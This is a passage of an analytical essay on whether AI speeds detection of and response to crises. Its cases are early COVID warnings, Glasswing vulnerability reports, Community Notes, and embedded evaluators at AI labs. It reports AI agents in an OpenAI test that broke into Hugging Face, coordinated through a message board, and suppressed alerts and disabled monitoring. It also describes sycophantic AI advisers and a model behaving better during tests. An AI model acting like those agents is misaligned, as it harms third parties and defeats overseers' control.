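Information also reached the authorities through less official routes. On 31 December, staff at the World Health Organization's headquarters saw a post on ProMED, an open website for early disease warnings, and asked the organization's China office to seek verification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020), the post was a machine translation of a Chinese media report, so an early AI tool helped an open network detect the outbreak. In mid-January, Thailand and Japan detected cases in travellers,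 which gave Chinese officials evidence that Wuhan's case criteria could not exclude.

China has since revised its law to let officials use the strictest controls before they know what is causing an outbreak, and to protect people who report one. The revised law took effect in September 2025. Rules from December 2025 require hospitals to monitor the number of visits to fever clinics, and the wider surveillance system also covers online drug sales and public opinion. Software that detects a rise in fever clinic visits in one district could raise an alarm without a local official having to report an outbreak.

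Dali Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better, but he thinks the first uncertain days will still be the hardest. Someone has to interpret the signal, and a local leader may still fear being blamed for a false alarm or for a correct warning that causes embarrassment.

### Who decides what the leader reads

Honest reports can also fail to reach a leader, because somebody has to choose and summarise them. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that leaders can keep the formal right to decide while whoever controls their information gains most of the actual power. Niu starts with Ming China, where the first emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself. No emperor could answer every document from the provinces, so secretaries began attaching slips with proposed replies. The emperor could reject a proposed reply, but then he had to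 work out another, so approving it was much easier.

Controlling the order in which a ruler sees documents can matter just as much. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who had started as messengers came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If a famine report reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it couldn't influence that decision.

AI can do both the drafting and the sorting. Suppose a minister's system searches 2,000 incident reports and displays the ten most relevant. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's terms, K has gone up, because the office processes far more material. But the minister has read only ten reports and can't see why the system left out the other 1,990.

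Niu doubts that an AI adviser would be franker with an autocrat than a frightened official would, because developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to reward agreement. A president who asks for reasons to keep a popular AI model running may get ten good ones and no mention of the danger. Niu compares this to the Qin court, where the chancellor Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse, then later prosecuted the officials who had said it was a deer.

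Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Niu suggests that such governments deal with failures internally before the public hears about them. They could also have fewer failures, and a count of public incidents can't distinguish between these explanations.

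Elected governments can have the same problem. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible childcare benefit fraud. In theory, case officers could review each file, but in practice flagged families could hardly clear their names. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the result was an unprecedented injustice. This fits the 2022 essay's argument fairly well, because an outside body exposed the error, though too late to spare the families. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examined six state AI systems, mostly for surveillance and policing, and found weak human oversight in both democracies and autocracies.

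As one remedy, Niu suggests making the sorting visible, for example by recording the evidence a system leaves out. The minister's staff could also read a random sample of the 1,990 missing reports. If 20 of those describe the same danger, a sample of 100 has about a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 300 about a 96% chance. Reading them takes time, so the minister would lose some of the speed that AI provided.

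### What a central AI regulator could learn sooner

Most of this evidence comes from China. A central AI regulator in a democracy would still operate alongside journalists and courts, but it would depend on AI laboratories for much of its information, and they have almost as much reason as Chinese cities to make their figures look good.

Automatic monitoring should help most with the physical side of AI development. A data centre uses a lot of electricity, which a meter can record continuously. The regulator can compare the readings with the power company's accounts and satellite images. AI could spot an undeclared training run this way long before the next quarterly report. But the regulator couldn't tell from the readings whether the resulting model was dangerous.

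Training logs, error reports and internal messages could reveal more, and AI can read far more of them than any team of inspectors. Like the visits to fever clinics, these records exist whether or not anybody intends to report a problem, because people create them in the course of their work. The regulator would need legal access to them. Staff who know that the regulator's software reads their messages may start discussing awkward results in person, much as Weibo's users learned to write in code.

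AI can do much less about a suspicion that nobody has written down. A researcher might think that a model behaves better during tests, but have no log that proves it. If the researcher could lose their job by speaking up, or delay a launch that the government wants, they may stay quiet, and software that reads reports faster will have nothing to find. Legal protection or a reward might persuade the researcher to talk, as might a newspaper or an outside evaluator that neither the laboratory nor the government can punish.

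## Whether dispersed actors can turn faster detection into joint action

A newspaper or an outside evaluator can publish a researcher's suspicion, but neither can switch off the model. Other people have to act on the warning, often together. In the 20-member network described earlier, the alarm took 2 days and getting every member to act took another 216. AI clearly makes alarms come earlier, and by late 2026 there was some evidence on whether it also helps people act on them.

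### Software flaws that people find faster than they fix

The technology site Clubic reported in November 2026 that public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by the middle of that month, over twice the total for all of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*). AI is responsible for much of the increase.

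In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects and keeps a public ledger of what happens to those flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck has counted the ledger's entries twice. The September figures below come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November figures come from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

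| | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to a project, not yet fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

In about two months the number of findings rose by 45% and the number of fixes by 7%.

A vulnerability finding protects users only after several groups have acted on it. Anthropic's staff first check that it is real. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that they had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by October, and calls their capacity the bottleneck. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then check the report again, write a fix that doesn't break anything else and release it. Finally, everyone who uses the software has to install the new version.

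Anthropic responded by passing more of the checking to the maintainers. It launched an opt-in scanner for projects and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low severity.

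The ledger probably makes the backlog look worse than it is. At 15 fixes every two months, maintainers would need about 54 years to deal with 4,866 reports, so many fixes are presumably under way or unrecorded. More than half of the open reports entered the ledger after the September count. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis that disputes part of VulnCheck's reading, notes that the ledger also omits whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products.

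Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). It owns the code and employs the engineers, so it can fix a flaw without waiting for another organisation. Central control may help, but the shortage of skilled people seems to matter more here than the number of approvals. A volunteer who runs a small project alone needs even fewer approvals than Microsoft and still can't keep up, while Microsoft has far more money to hire skilled people. Microsoft is also a central authority only over its own products.

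AI could relieve the shortage by writing the fixes too. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two mid-2026 models to repair six serious and complicated flaws. The models seldom produced a complete fix. They often blocked some routes of attack but left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Stronger models have come out since, so this result may not last long, and simpler flaws should be easier to fix. But even a perfect fix needs a maintainer to accept it and users to install it.

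Slow installation can make early detection dangerous. When a project releases a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw, and Google's researchers think attackers may now use AI for this. A user who hasn't installed the fix may then be less safe than before anyone reported the flaw. The damage has so far grown more slowly than the number of disclosures. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, up from 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) credits Anthropic with 442 published flaws and reports only two that attackers are known to have used.

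Science may face a similar backlog. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validation the new bottleneck. It expects a wave of AI-generated ideas that will need checking, and says peer review will need new approaches to cope.

A longer backlog doesn't have to slow progress. A laboratory that can run five experiments a year is better off choosing them from 50 ideas than from ten, provided it can tell which ideas are best. The same applies to a maintainer with 45 reports, if AI can reliably rank the worst flaw first. Stenberg's results suggest that AI couldn't yet do that well enough for curl.

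### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two companies, a group of outside investigators and several state governments then had to respond to the same incident. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The last column counts days from the start of the attack, which Fortune (2026) puts at 9 July.

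| Date | What happened | Day |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. | −44 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. Staff trace the activity to a test, and the on-call team advises that the test needn't stop. | −12 |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes a compromised server offline. It resumes the tests two days later. | −4 |
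| 9 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins. | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends after Hugging Face cuts off access. | 4 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it, and says it has told law enforcement. | 7 |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare evidence and connect the attack to OpenAI's agents. | 11 |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. | 12 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved. | 16 |
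| By 4 August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records. | 26 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports. | 48 |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI. | 83 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI. | 130 |

Hugging Face quickly handled the parts of the response it could do alone. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and other AI agents analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken the company days. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the attackers' last action came about four and a half days after their first. The commercial models Hugging Face tried first refused to process the attack data because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it used an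 open-weight model on its own computers.

Finding out who was responsible took another week, because each company held part of the evidence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. Three days later, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and got in touch again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies made the connection that day.

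AI could probably have shortened that week. If Hugging Face had sent the main AI developers a list of suspicious accounts and server names on 16 July, the developers' software could have searched their logs for matches almost at once. OpenAI might then have stopped its tests before 19 July, when agents broke further into its systems. But a victim that doesn't know who attacked it may not want to send its evidence to the most likely suspects.

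The most harmful delay happened inside OpenAI, the only organisation that could have stopped the test. Its monitoring raised an alert 23 days before anybody connected the agents to Hugging Face, and the staff who investigated had already traced the activity to the right test. Some employees knew about the message board that the agents had improvised, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp its importance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. The company had complete authority over the system and its detection worked, yet it let the test continue. The shutdown was slow too, as OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work with that family of models, then found another copy on 29 July.

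OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response. Its AI monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and if staff can't rule out a false alarm in another 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The new default may help as much as the monitoring, because staff would need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop the test. However, the monitors aren't fully reliable. In October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

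The outside investigation shows that AI can help a small watchdog work faster. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The investigators had about 1,300 long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. At an hour per transcript, three people working full time would have needed almost 11 weeks for the transcripts alone. The investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and published four weeks after they first arrived.

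But OpenAI decided which dates they could examine. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to investigate how well the company had responded. AI could help them read faster, but it couldn't give them access to anything OpenAI chose to leave out.

California's government had no right to hear about the attack either. Mission Local reports that at a hearing on 10 August, a state official said the attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report covered incidents. A central regulator working under that law would have learned of the attack from the news. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, which the law hadn't required either.

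California used its legal powers to obtain information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. California is seeking financial penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

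The two companies contained this attack within weeks, while the state took more than four months just to ask a court for an order. The delay did little harm here because OpenAI cooperated once it understood what had happened, but it would have been far too long if a developer had refused to shut its model down.

### Community Notes

On the social network X, people who disagree with one another can often act together within hours. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm publishes those that people with different viewpoints find helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, with only people rating them.

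X has since put that division of labour into practice. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers have made the system faster and increased its output of helpful notes. Eight AI bots now write half of all notes, according to the title of an article it cites. If so, many of the network's apparently separate fact-checks come from the same few authors.

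*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes by one AI writer with notes by human contributors. Raters found 13% of the AI's notes helpful and 1% unhelpful, compared with 18% and 4% of the human notes. The AI's successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to be rated helpful and the human ones 5.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI was also at a disadvantage because it had to submit its notes later and they collected fewer ratings. Its success rate was still higher than that of about 85% of the human writers, so a minority of very good writers must be raising the human average.

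More than four-fifths of the notes of either kind failed to win enough agreement. AI can supply more drafts, but raters have limited time to review them. X has also tried to speed up agreement through Collaborative Notes, which *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) dates to February 2026. In this system, X's Grok model drafts a note and then revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. These revisions might turn a note that half the raters dislike into one that most can accept.

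Once a note has enough support, it appears under the post without further approval. Evaluators could use a similar rule for warnings about AI models. If enough of them, including some who usually disagree, rated a warning as credible, it could trigger a short pause that developers had agreed to in advance. The stakes would be much higher than with a misleading note on a post, because a mistaken pause could cost a company millions, and its rivals would have a reason to influence the raters.

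### Teams of AI agents

Real institutions are hard to experiment on, but researchers can give teams of AI agents the same task and change only how each team is organised. Google's *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) did this in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and three families of models. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents working independently, agents reporting to a coordinator, agents dealing directly with one another, and agents that both reported to a coordinator and dealt directly with one another. All had the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

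No team structure was best for every task, and a structure that suited the task poorly made performance worse. Teams helped less when a single agent could already do the task fairly well, and they seemed to lose efficiency on work that needed many tools. Errors spread further in teams without a central check.

A central check can reduce errors but delay the report. Suppose, as an invented example, that five agents each analyse part of an incident for five hours, and each has a 10% chance of making a serious error. Without checking, the chance that the final report contains at least one error is 41%. A coordinator who catches 80% of the errors reduces it to about 10%. But if checking takes an hour per part and starts when the agents finish, the report takes ten hours instead of five. Several checkers working at once would shorten the delay, and AI makes extra checkers cheap.

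The agents in the Hugging Face incident organised themselves without an imposed structure. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message, and about 1,200 had taken part by 13 July. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments. Others developed conventions for claiming a task or telling the rest to stop. Dispersed agents can evidently move from first contact to joint action within hours, though these agents did so partly by creating some central coordination themselves.

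The agents had an easier problem than most institutions do, because they were all trying to beat the same test and many ran on the same model. In Google's experiments, too, the members of a team worked on a shared task. A regulator, a newspaper and an AI company often want different things, and better agents will help each argue for what it wants. The experiments should therefore tell us more about dividing up work within one institution, or among allies such as evaluators studying the same model, than about getting opponents to agree. Researchers also decide which agent is in charge in an experiment, whereas a company ordered to withdraw its model can spend months disputing whether the sender had any right to give the order.

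## Who gets capable AI first

Google's researchers gave every team in their experiments the same tools and computing budget. Real institutions start with very different ones, and a tool speeds up only institutions that have it and can use it. A model that can read a thousand incident reports in a minute doesn't help an agency whose rules forbid staff to upload them. An institution's adoption gap is how far its use of AI lags behind what AI can do, compared with other institutions. A side that gets its tools two years late could end up slower than its rival, even if its structure would otherwise have made it faster.

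### Why the US government fell behind

Lizka Vaintrob argues in Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US federal government is falling behind companies in adopting AI and that the gap will probably grow. In early 2025, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be AI-related, and public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did.

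Much of the delay comes before an agency starts using the software. It has to get through complicated procurement rules and meet strict security requirements, often with old computer systems. Its data may be sensitive, subject to different policies in different offices, or still on paper. It has few technical staff, and people who take a risk on something new get little reward if it works. Goldfarb's evidence of rapid spread is mostly about individuals using chatbots, and they face few of these obstacles. Competition also pushes companies to adopt AI, and the money and experience they gain from using it make it easier to use more.

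Vaintrob adds that even a constant lag would produce a growing gap if AI progress accelerates. Suppose, as an invented example, that the length of task a model can finish alone doubles every six months, and an agency always uses models that are a year old. When companies' models can do 8-hour tasks, the agency's can do 2-hour tasks. A year later, the figures are 32 hours and 8 hours. The difference has grown from 6 hours to 24, but the companies' models can still handle tasks four times as long. That ratio grows only if the lag gets longer or progress speeds up.

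According to a letter by Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also estimated, with high uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in the research. In the invented example, twice the rate would mean doubling every three months, and the same one-year lag would leave the agency's models behind by a factor of 16.

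Using older tools may slow a response less than it sounds. The hypothetical central authority described earlier needs 100 days without AI and 55 with tools that make detection, analysis and drafting ten times faster. If its older tools make those steps only three times faster, it needs 67 days. Compared with the best tools, older ones add 12 days, while having none adds 45. An ordinary model that every analyst may use today could therefore be more useful than a contract for the best one next year. The exception is work that only the best models can do, which might include detecting another frontier model's attempt to hide something.

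### Where the government's AI is

When Vaintrob wrote, the Department of Defense accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, although it had historically accounted for a minority of federal IT spending.

Contracts are a rough measure of use, though. One contract might give 10,000 employees a chatbot, while another might pay for a prototype nobody uses. Agencies can also get AI through systems they already have. In January 2025, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT that agencies could run in their existing Microsoft cloud accounts. Civilian agencies disclosed more than twice as many AI uses in 2024 as in 2023, and by 2026 the Department of Transportation was drafting rules with Gemini and sorting comments with AI agents. So Vaintrob's figures probably overstate how far behind civilian agencies are now, and they can't show whether the military's share has changed.

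The split matters because civilian offices would handle much of an AI emergency. A government can lead the world in military AI and still take months to work out whether a company's new model is safe. Vaintrob suggests that AI could help the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) test new AI systems quickly, the cybersecurity agency look for weaknesses continuously, and the export control office monitor compliance automatically.

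### Too little AI, or too much at once

Vaintrob sees two dangers in slow adoption. One is that the government might become unable to check that an advanced model is safe, supervise AI agents or follow events that move faster than its staff can read about them. AI companies would then in effect regulate themselves.

The other danger is that the government adopts very little AI until a crisis and then adopts a lot in a hurry. Agencies would have less time to test the systems, which by then would be more capable and therefore more dangerous to deploy untested. If only a few companies sold the best models, the government would also have less bargaining power.

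Adopting the tools late doesn't recover much of the lost time either. Suppose the hypothetical authority has no AI tools when the problem starts. It detects the danger on day 10 and immediately starts an emergency purchase, which takes 20 days. By the time the tools arrive, its staff have finished the analysis by hand. The tools still cut drafting from 20 days to 2, so the response takes 82 days, compared with 55 if the tools had been in place beforehand. Buying them during the crisis saves 18 of a possible 45 days, even if everything works the first time.

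Vaintrob proposes mostly remedies that can be arranged in advance, such as teams of AI experts whom agencies could borrow at short notice, or rules that let one agency rely on another's security approval. She also concedes that steady adoption has risks. An agency that depends on an AI company for its daily work may find it harder to oversee that company, and other countries might respond to American adoption by speeding up their own.

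### Executives, companies and outside checks

It also matters who has AI within the government. Vaintrob warns that parts of the government that use AI well could take over more responsibility because they can handle more. An executive agency might be far behind the companies but still well ahead of the courts and legislators who are supposed to restrain it.

AI companies are even harder to classify. They count as members of the pluralist network, but each controls its own systems centrally and uses models it hasn't released. The network has the best AI in the world if it includes these companies, but otherwise it has mostly the models they choose to sell.

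The table compares what each kind of institution typically has in the United States or a similar democracy.

| Institution | Models it can use | Data on AI companies' systems | What the law lets it do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its own, including unreleased ones | Almost everything it records about its own | Stop its own systems without asking anyone |
| Executive agency | Mostly released models that it has approved | What the law makes companies report, and what they volunteer | Issue orders within the powers that statutes give it |
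| Legislature | Released models approved for staff | What witnesses and companies tell it | Pass laws and question witnesses |
| Court | Released models, if its rules allow them | Evidence from the parties to a case | Issue binding orders once somebody has sued |
| Outside evaluator | Released models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | Whatever the agreement covers | Publish within the agreement, but order nothing |
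| Newspaper | Released models | Leaks, interviews and public documents | Publish, but order nothing |

Only the AI company has the best models, the data and the right to act at once, which explains why OpenAI alone could have stopped the Hugging Face attack before it began. Better AI would help a newspaper read leaked documents, for example, but the newspaper would still need someone to leak them.

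In the weeks after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked the company about the parts missing from the public report, in a letter dated 27 November. A week later, White replied that Anthropic could not share the full version or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and mentioned Anthropic's continuing work with the government's AI Security Institute on the safety and security of its models. Britain's executive therefore had a working relationship with the company, while a committee of its legislature had only the published version of the report.

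### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators gained the most access during 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit METR study their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But access varied by project. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, although it didn't remove anything.

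The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can remove information in categories set beforehand, and it decides which information falls into them.

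The assessment METR published on 5 November shows how much a company can remove under terms like these. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so and to describe which conclusions depended on the redacted material, so readers know roughly how much is missing. But a regulator who wanted to act on the report would have to trust METR's judgement or spend weeks trying to get the evidence, which would use up some of the time that the evaluators' access had saved.

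OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with a narrower task:

- A team of six from Apollo Research has four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anybody would notice, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
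- Transluce spends six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- Goodfire studies what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. To Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

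Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

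The criticism about Slack seems especially important after the Hugging Face attack. Some employees already knew about the agents' message board by June. An assessor who could read staff discussions might have asked about it then, while one limited to selected training records and pre-approved colleagues might have missed it.

None of this yet provides a quick warning. Apollo's four months run until about March 2027, and an AI emergency could be over long before Apollo's reports appear. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can also report incidents, which would be much quicker. But when it was published in September, there were no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.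 Until a law guarantees the evaluators' access, it depends on agreements with the companies they examine.

### The narrow corridor

Unequal access to AI could also change how free a country is. In a 2019 book, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society balance each other's power. Bullock and colleagues take up this idea and think the balance depends partly on technology, so it is not guaranteed to survive artificial general intelligence. They focus mainly on systems that match or beat the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual work.

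A country could leave the corridor on either side. AI could give the state so much power to watch and control people that it becomes a "despotic Leviathan". Or companies and other private actors could gain so much from AI that the state loses its legitimacy and can no longer govern them, making it an "absent Leviathan".

Bullock and colleagues look for these changes at three levels: decisions by individual officials, the structure of agencies, and the ways citizens influence the government. At the first level, for example, a caseworker today can use discretion or refuse an order that seems unjust. Software that replaced the caseworker would apply the rule to everyone the same day. This would make the state faster, but it would also remove an informal veto point.

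Vaintrob's evidence from 2025 suggests an absent Leviathan, at least in the civilian offices that would oversee AI, and several events of 2026 fit that description. California had no right to be told about the Hugging Face attack, and a parliamentary committee couldn't see the evidence behind a report on how fast AI was speeding up AI research. But the state is hardly absent, since it can subpoena a company's records and then sue the company to enforce the law.

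The military's large share of AI contracts is a reason to worry about the state having too much power over its people. It doesn't show that anyone is using AI against citizens, but it suggests that the parts of the government with the most AI have been the ones with the most force. The same state could then be too weak to oversee an AI company yet strong enough to frighten its own population. A crisis could make this worse if the executive adopted AI in a hurry while courts and legislators kept working at their old speed, leaving them even less chance of stopping a bad order before officials carried it out.

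## Whether faster decisions bring worse errors

When a government carries out its orders faster, people have less time to stop a bad one. Readers argued about this in the comments under *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on surveillance that Vaniver published on the forum LessWrong in April 2026. Vaniver suggested writing immigration rules that American cities would be comfortable with, then using the new technology to enforce them cheaply. One commenter objected that this assumes the government will always do what people want, and preferred to keep "some sand in the gears" so that a government that goes wrong can't do too much damage too quickly.

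A reply defended speed much more strongly. Its writer thought technology was reaching a point where slow government would lead directly to human extinction unless a faster government replaced it. The writer's example was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which immune systems might not recognise. After about two years of discussion, there was still no ban. The writer found that delay acceptable at the current rate of progress, but not if progress were ten times faster.

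One sceptic in the thread paraphrased a remark by the economics blogger Noah Smith that dictators can get things done, including stupid things, because nobody can tell them no. On this view, a fast government is no more likely to be right than a slow one and may be more likely to be wrong. The defender of speed answered that "responding at all is better than not responding". This writer considered Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production, obviously good and the Food and Drug Administration's slowness obviously bad, but admitted that governments have made many terrible decisions and wasn't sure that a dedicated pandemic office would have improved the early response to COVID-19.

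Operation Warp Speed does not quite fit either side's argument. The government saved time by paying companies to start manufacturing vaccines before their trials had finished, and the trials still checked whether the vaccines worked. This shows that faster decisions need not be less accurate, but not that any response is better than none. That second claim depends partly on whether the response can be undone. Nobody can undo a military strike on a data centre, while a regulator can lift a mistaken pause on an AI model the following week.

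### Two reviewers and two kinds of mistake

People who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines how an organisation's structure combines these mistakes. It compares a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a polyarchy, in which several units decide separately and any of them can go ahead alone.

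Suppose two people review the evidence on whether to halt an AI model. Each flags a dangerous model with probability 0.8 and a harmless one with probability 0.2, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree, they halt 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of harmless ones. If either can order a halt, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it, so they halt 96% of dangerous models, but also 36% of harmless ones. AI might then improve each reviewer's probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05.

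| Who decides | Real dangers halted | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Two unaided, both must agree | 64% | 4% |
| Two unaided, either can halt | 96% | 36% |
| One reviewer with AI | 95% | 5% |
| Two with AI, both must agree | 90% | 0.3% |
| Two with AI, either can halt | 99.8% | 9.8% |

Sah and Stiglitz call the hierarchy centralized and the polyarchy decentralized, but those labels don't fit every government. A leader who needs nobody's agreement is a single reviewer. An American agency that needs White House approval works like their hierarchy, and so does a pluralist network whose members must all agree. A network in which one cloud provider can cut off a dangerous model works like their polyarchy. The effect of requiring two approvals also depends on the default. It makes a model harder to halt if the approvals are needed to stop it, but harder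 to release if they are needed beforehand, since either reviewer can then block the release.

A faster decision can make one kind of error rarer and another more common. In the invented authority described earlier, approval took 40 days. Suppose that was two consecutive 20-day reviews. Dropping the second reviewer saves 20 days. The authority then halts 80% of the real dangers instead of 64%, but it also halts five times as many harmless models.

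AI could give the authority the same 20 days without that trade-off. If it halves the time each review takes and improves accuracy as in the table, both reviewers finish in 20 days and halt 90% of real dangers and 0.3% of harmless models. Both rates are better than those of one unaided reviewer, who takes just as long. This only works if the reviewers spend their 20 days reading and analysing, not waiting for a meeting. An institution could also use AI to lower its standards, as the Transportation Department's wish for "good enough" rules suggests, and end up faster but less accurate.

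The claim that any response beats none depends on how much harm a missed danger does compared with a mistaken halt. Suppose two unaided reviewers assess 100 alarms, of which 10 are real. Letting either reviewer order a halt stops 3.2 more real dangers than requiring both to agree, but it also stops about 29 more harmless models. That is worth it if missing a danger does more than nine times as much harm as a mistaken halt, which is surely true for a threat to human survival but may not be for an ordinary product fault. The ratio also leaves out the risk that companies might stop taking halts seriously, since about three-quarters of them would be mistakes when either reviewer can order one.

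With AI, the break-even ratio is still nine, because the reviewers' two error rates fall together in this example. But the choice of rule matters much less, so people who disagree about how cautious to be would have less to argue about. Letting either reviewer order a halt now stops only one more real danger and about nine more harmless models per 100 alarms.

### How better judgement can save time

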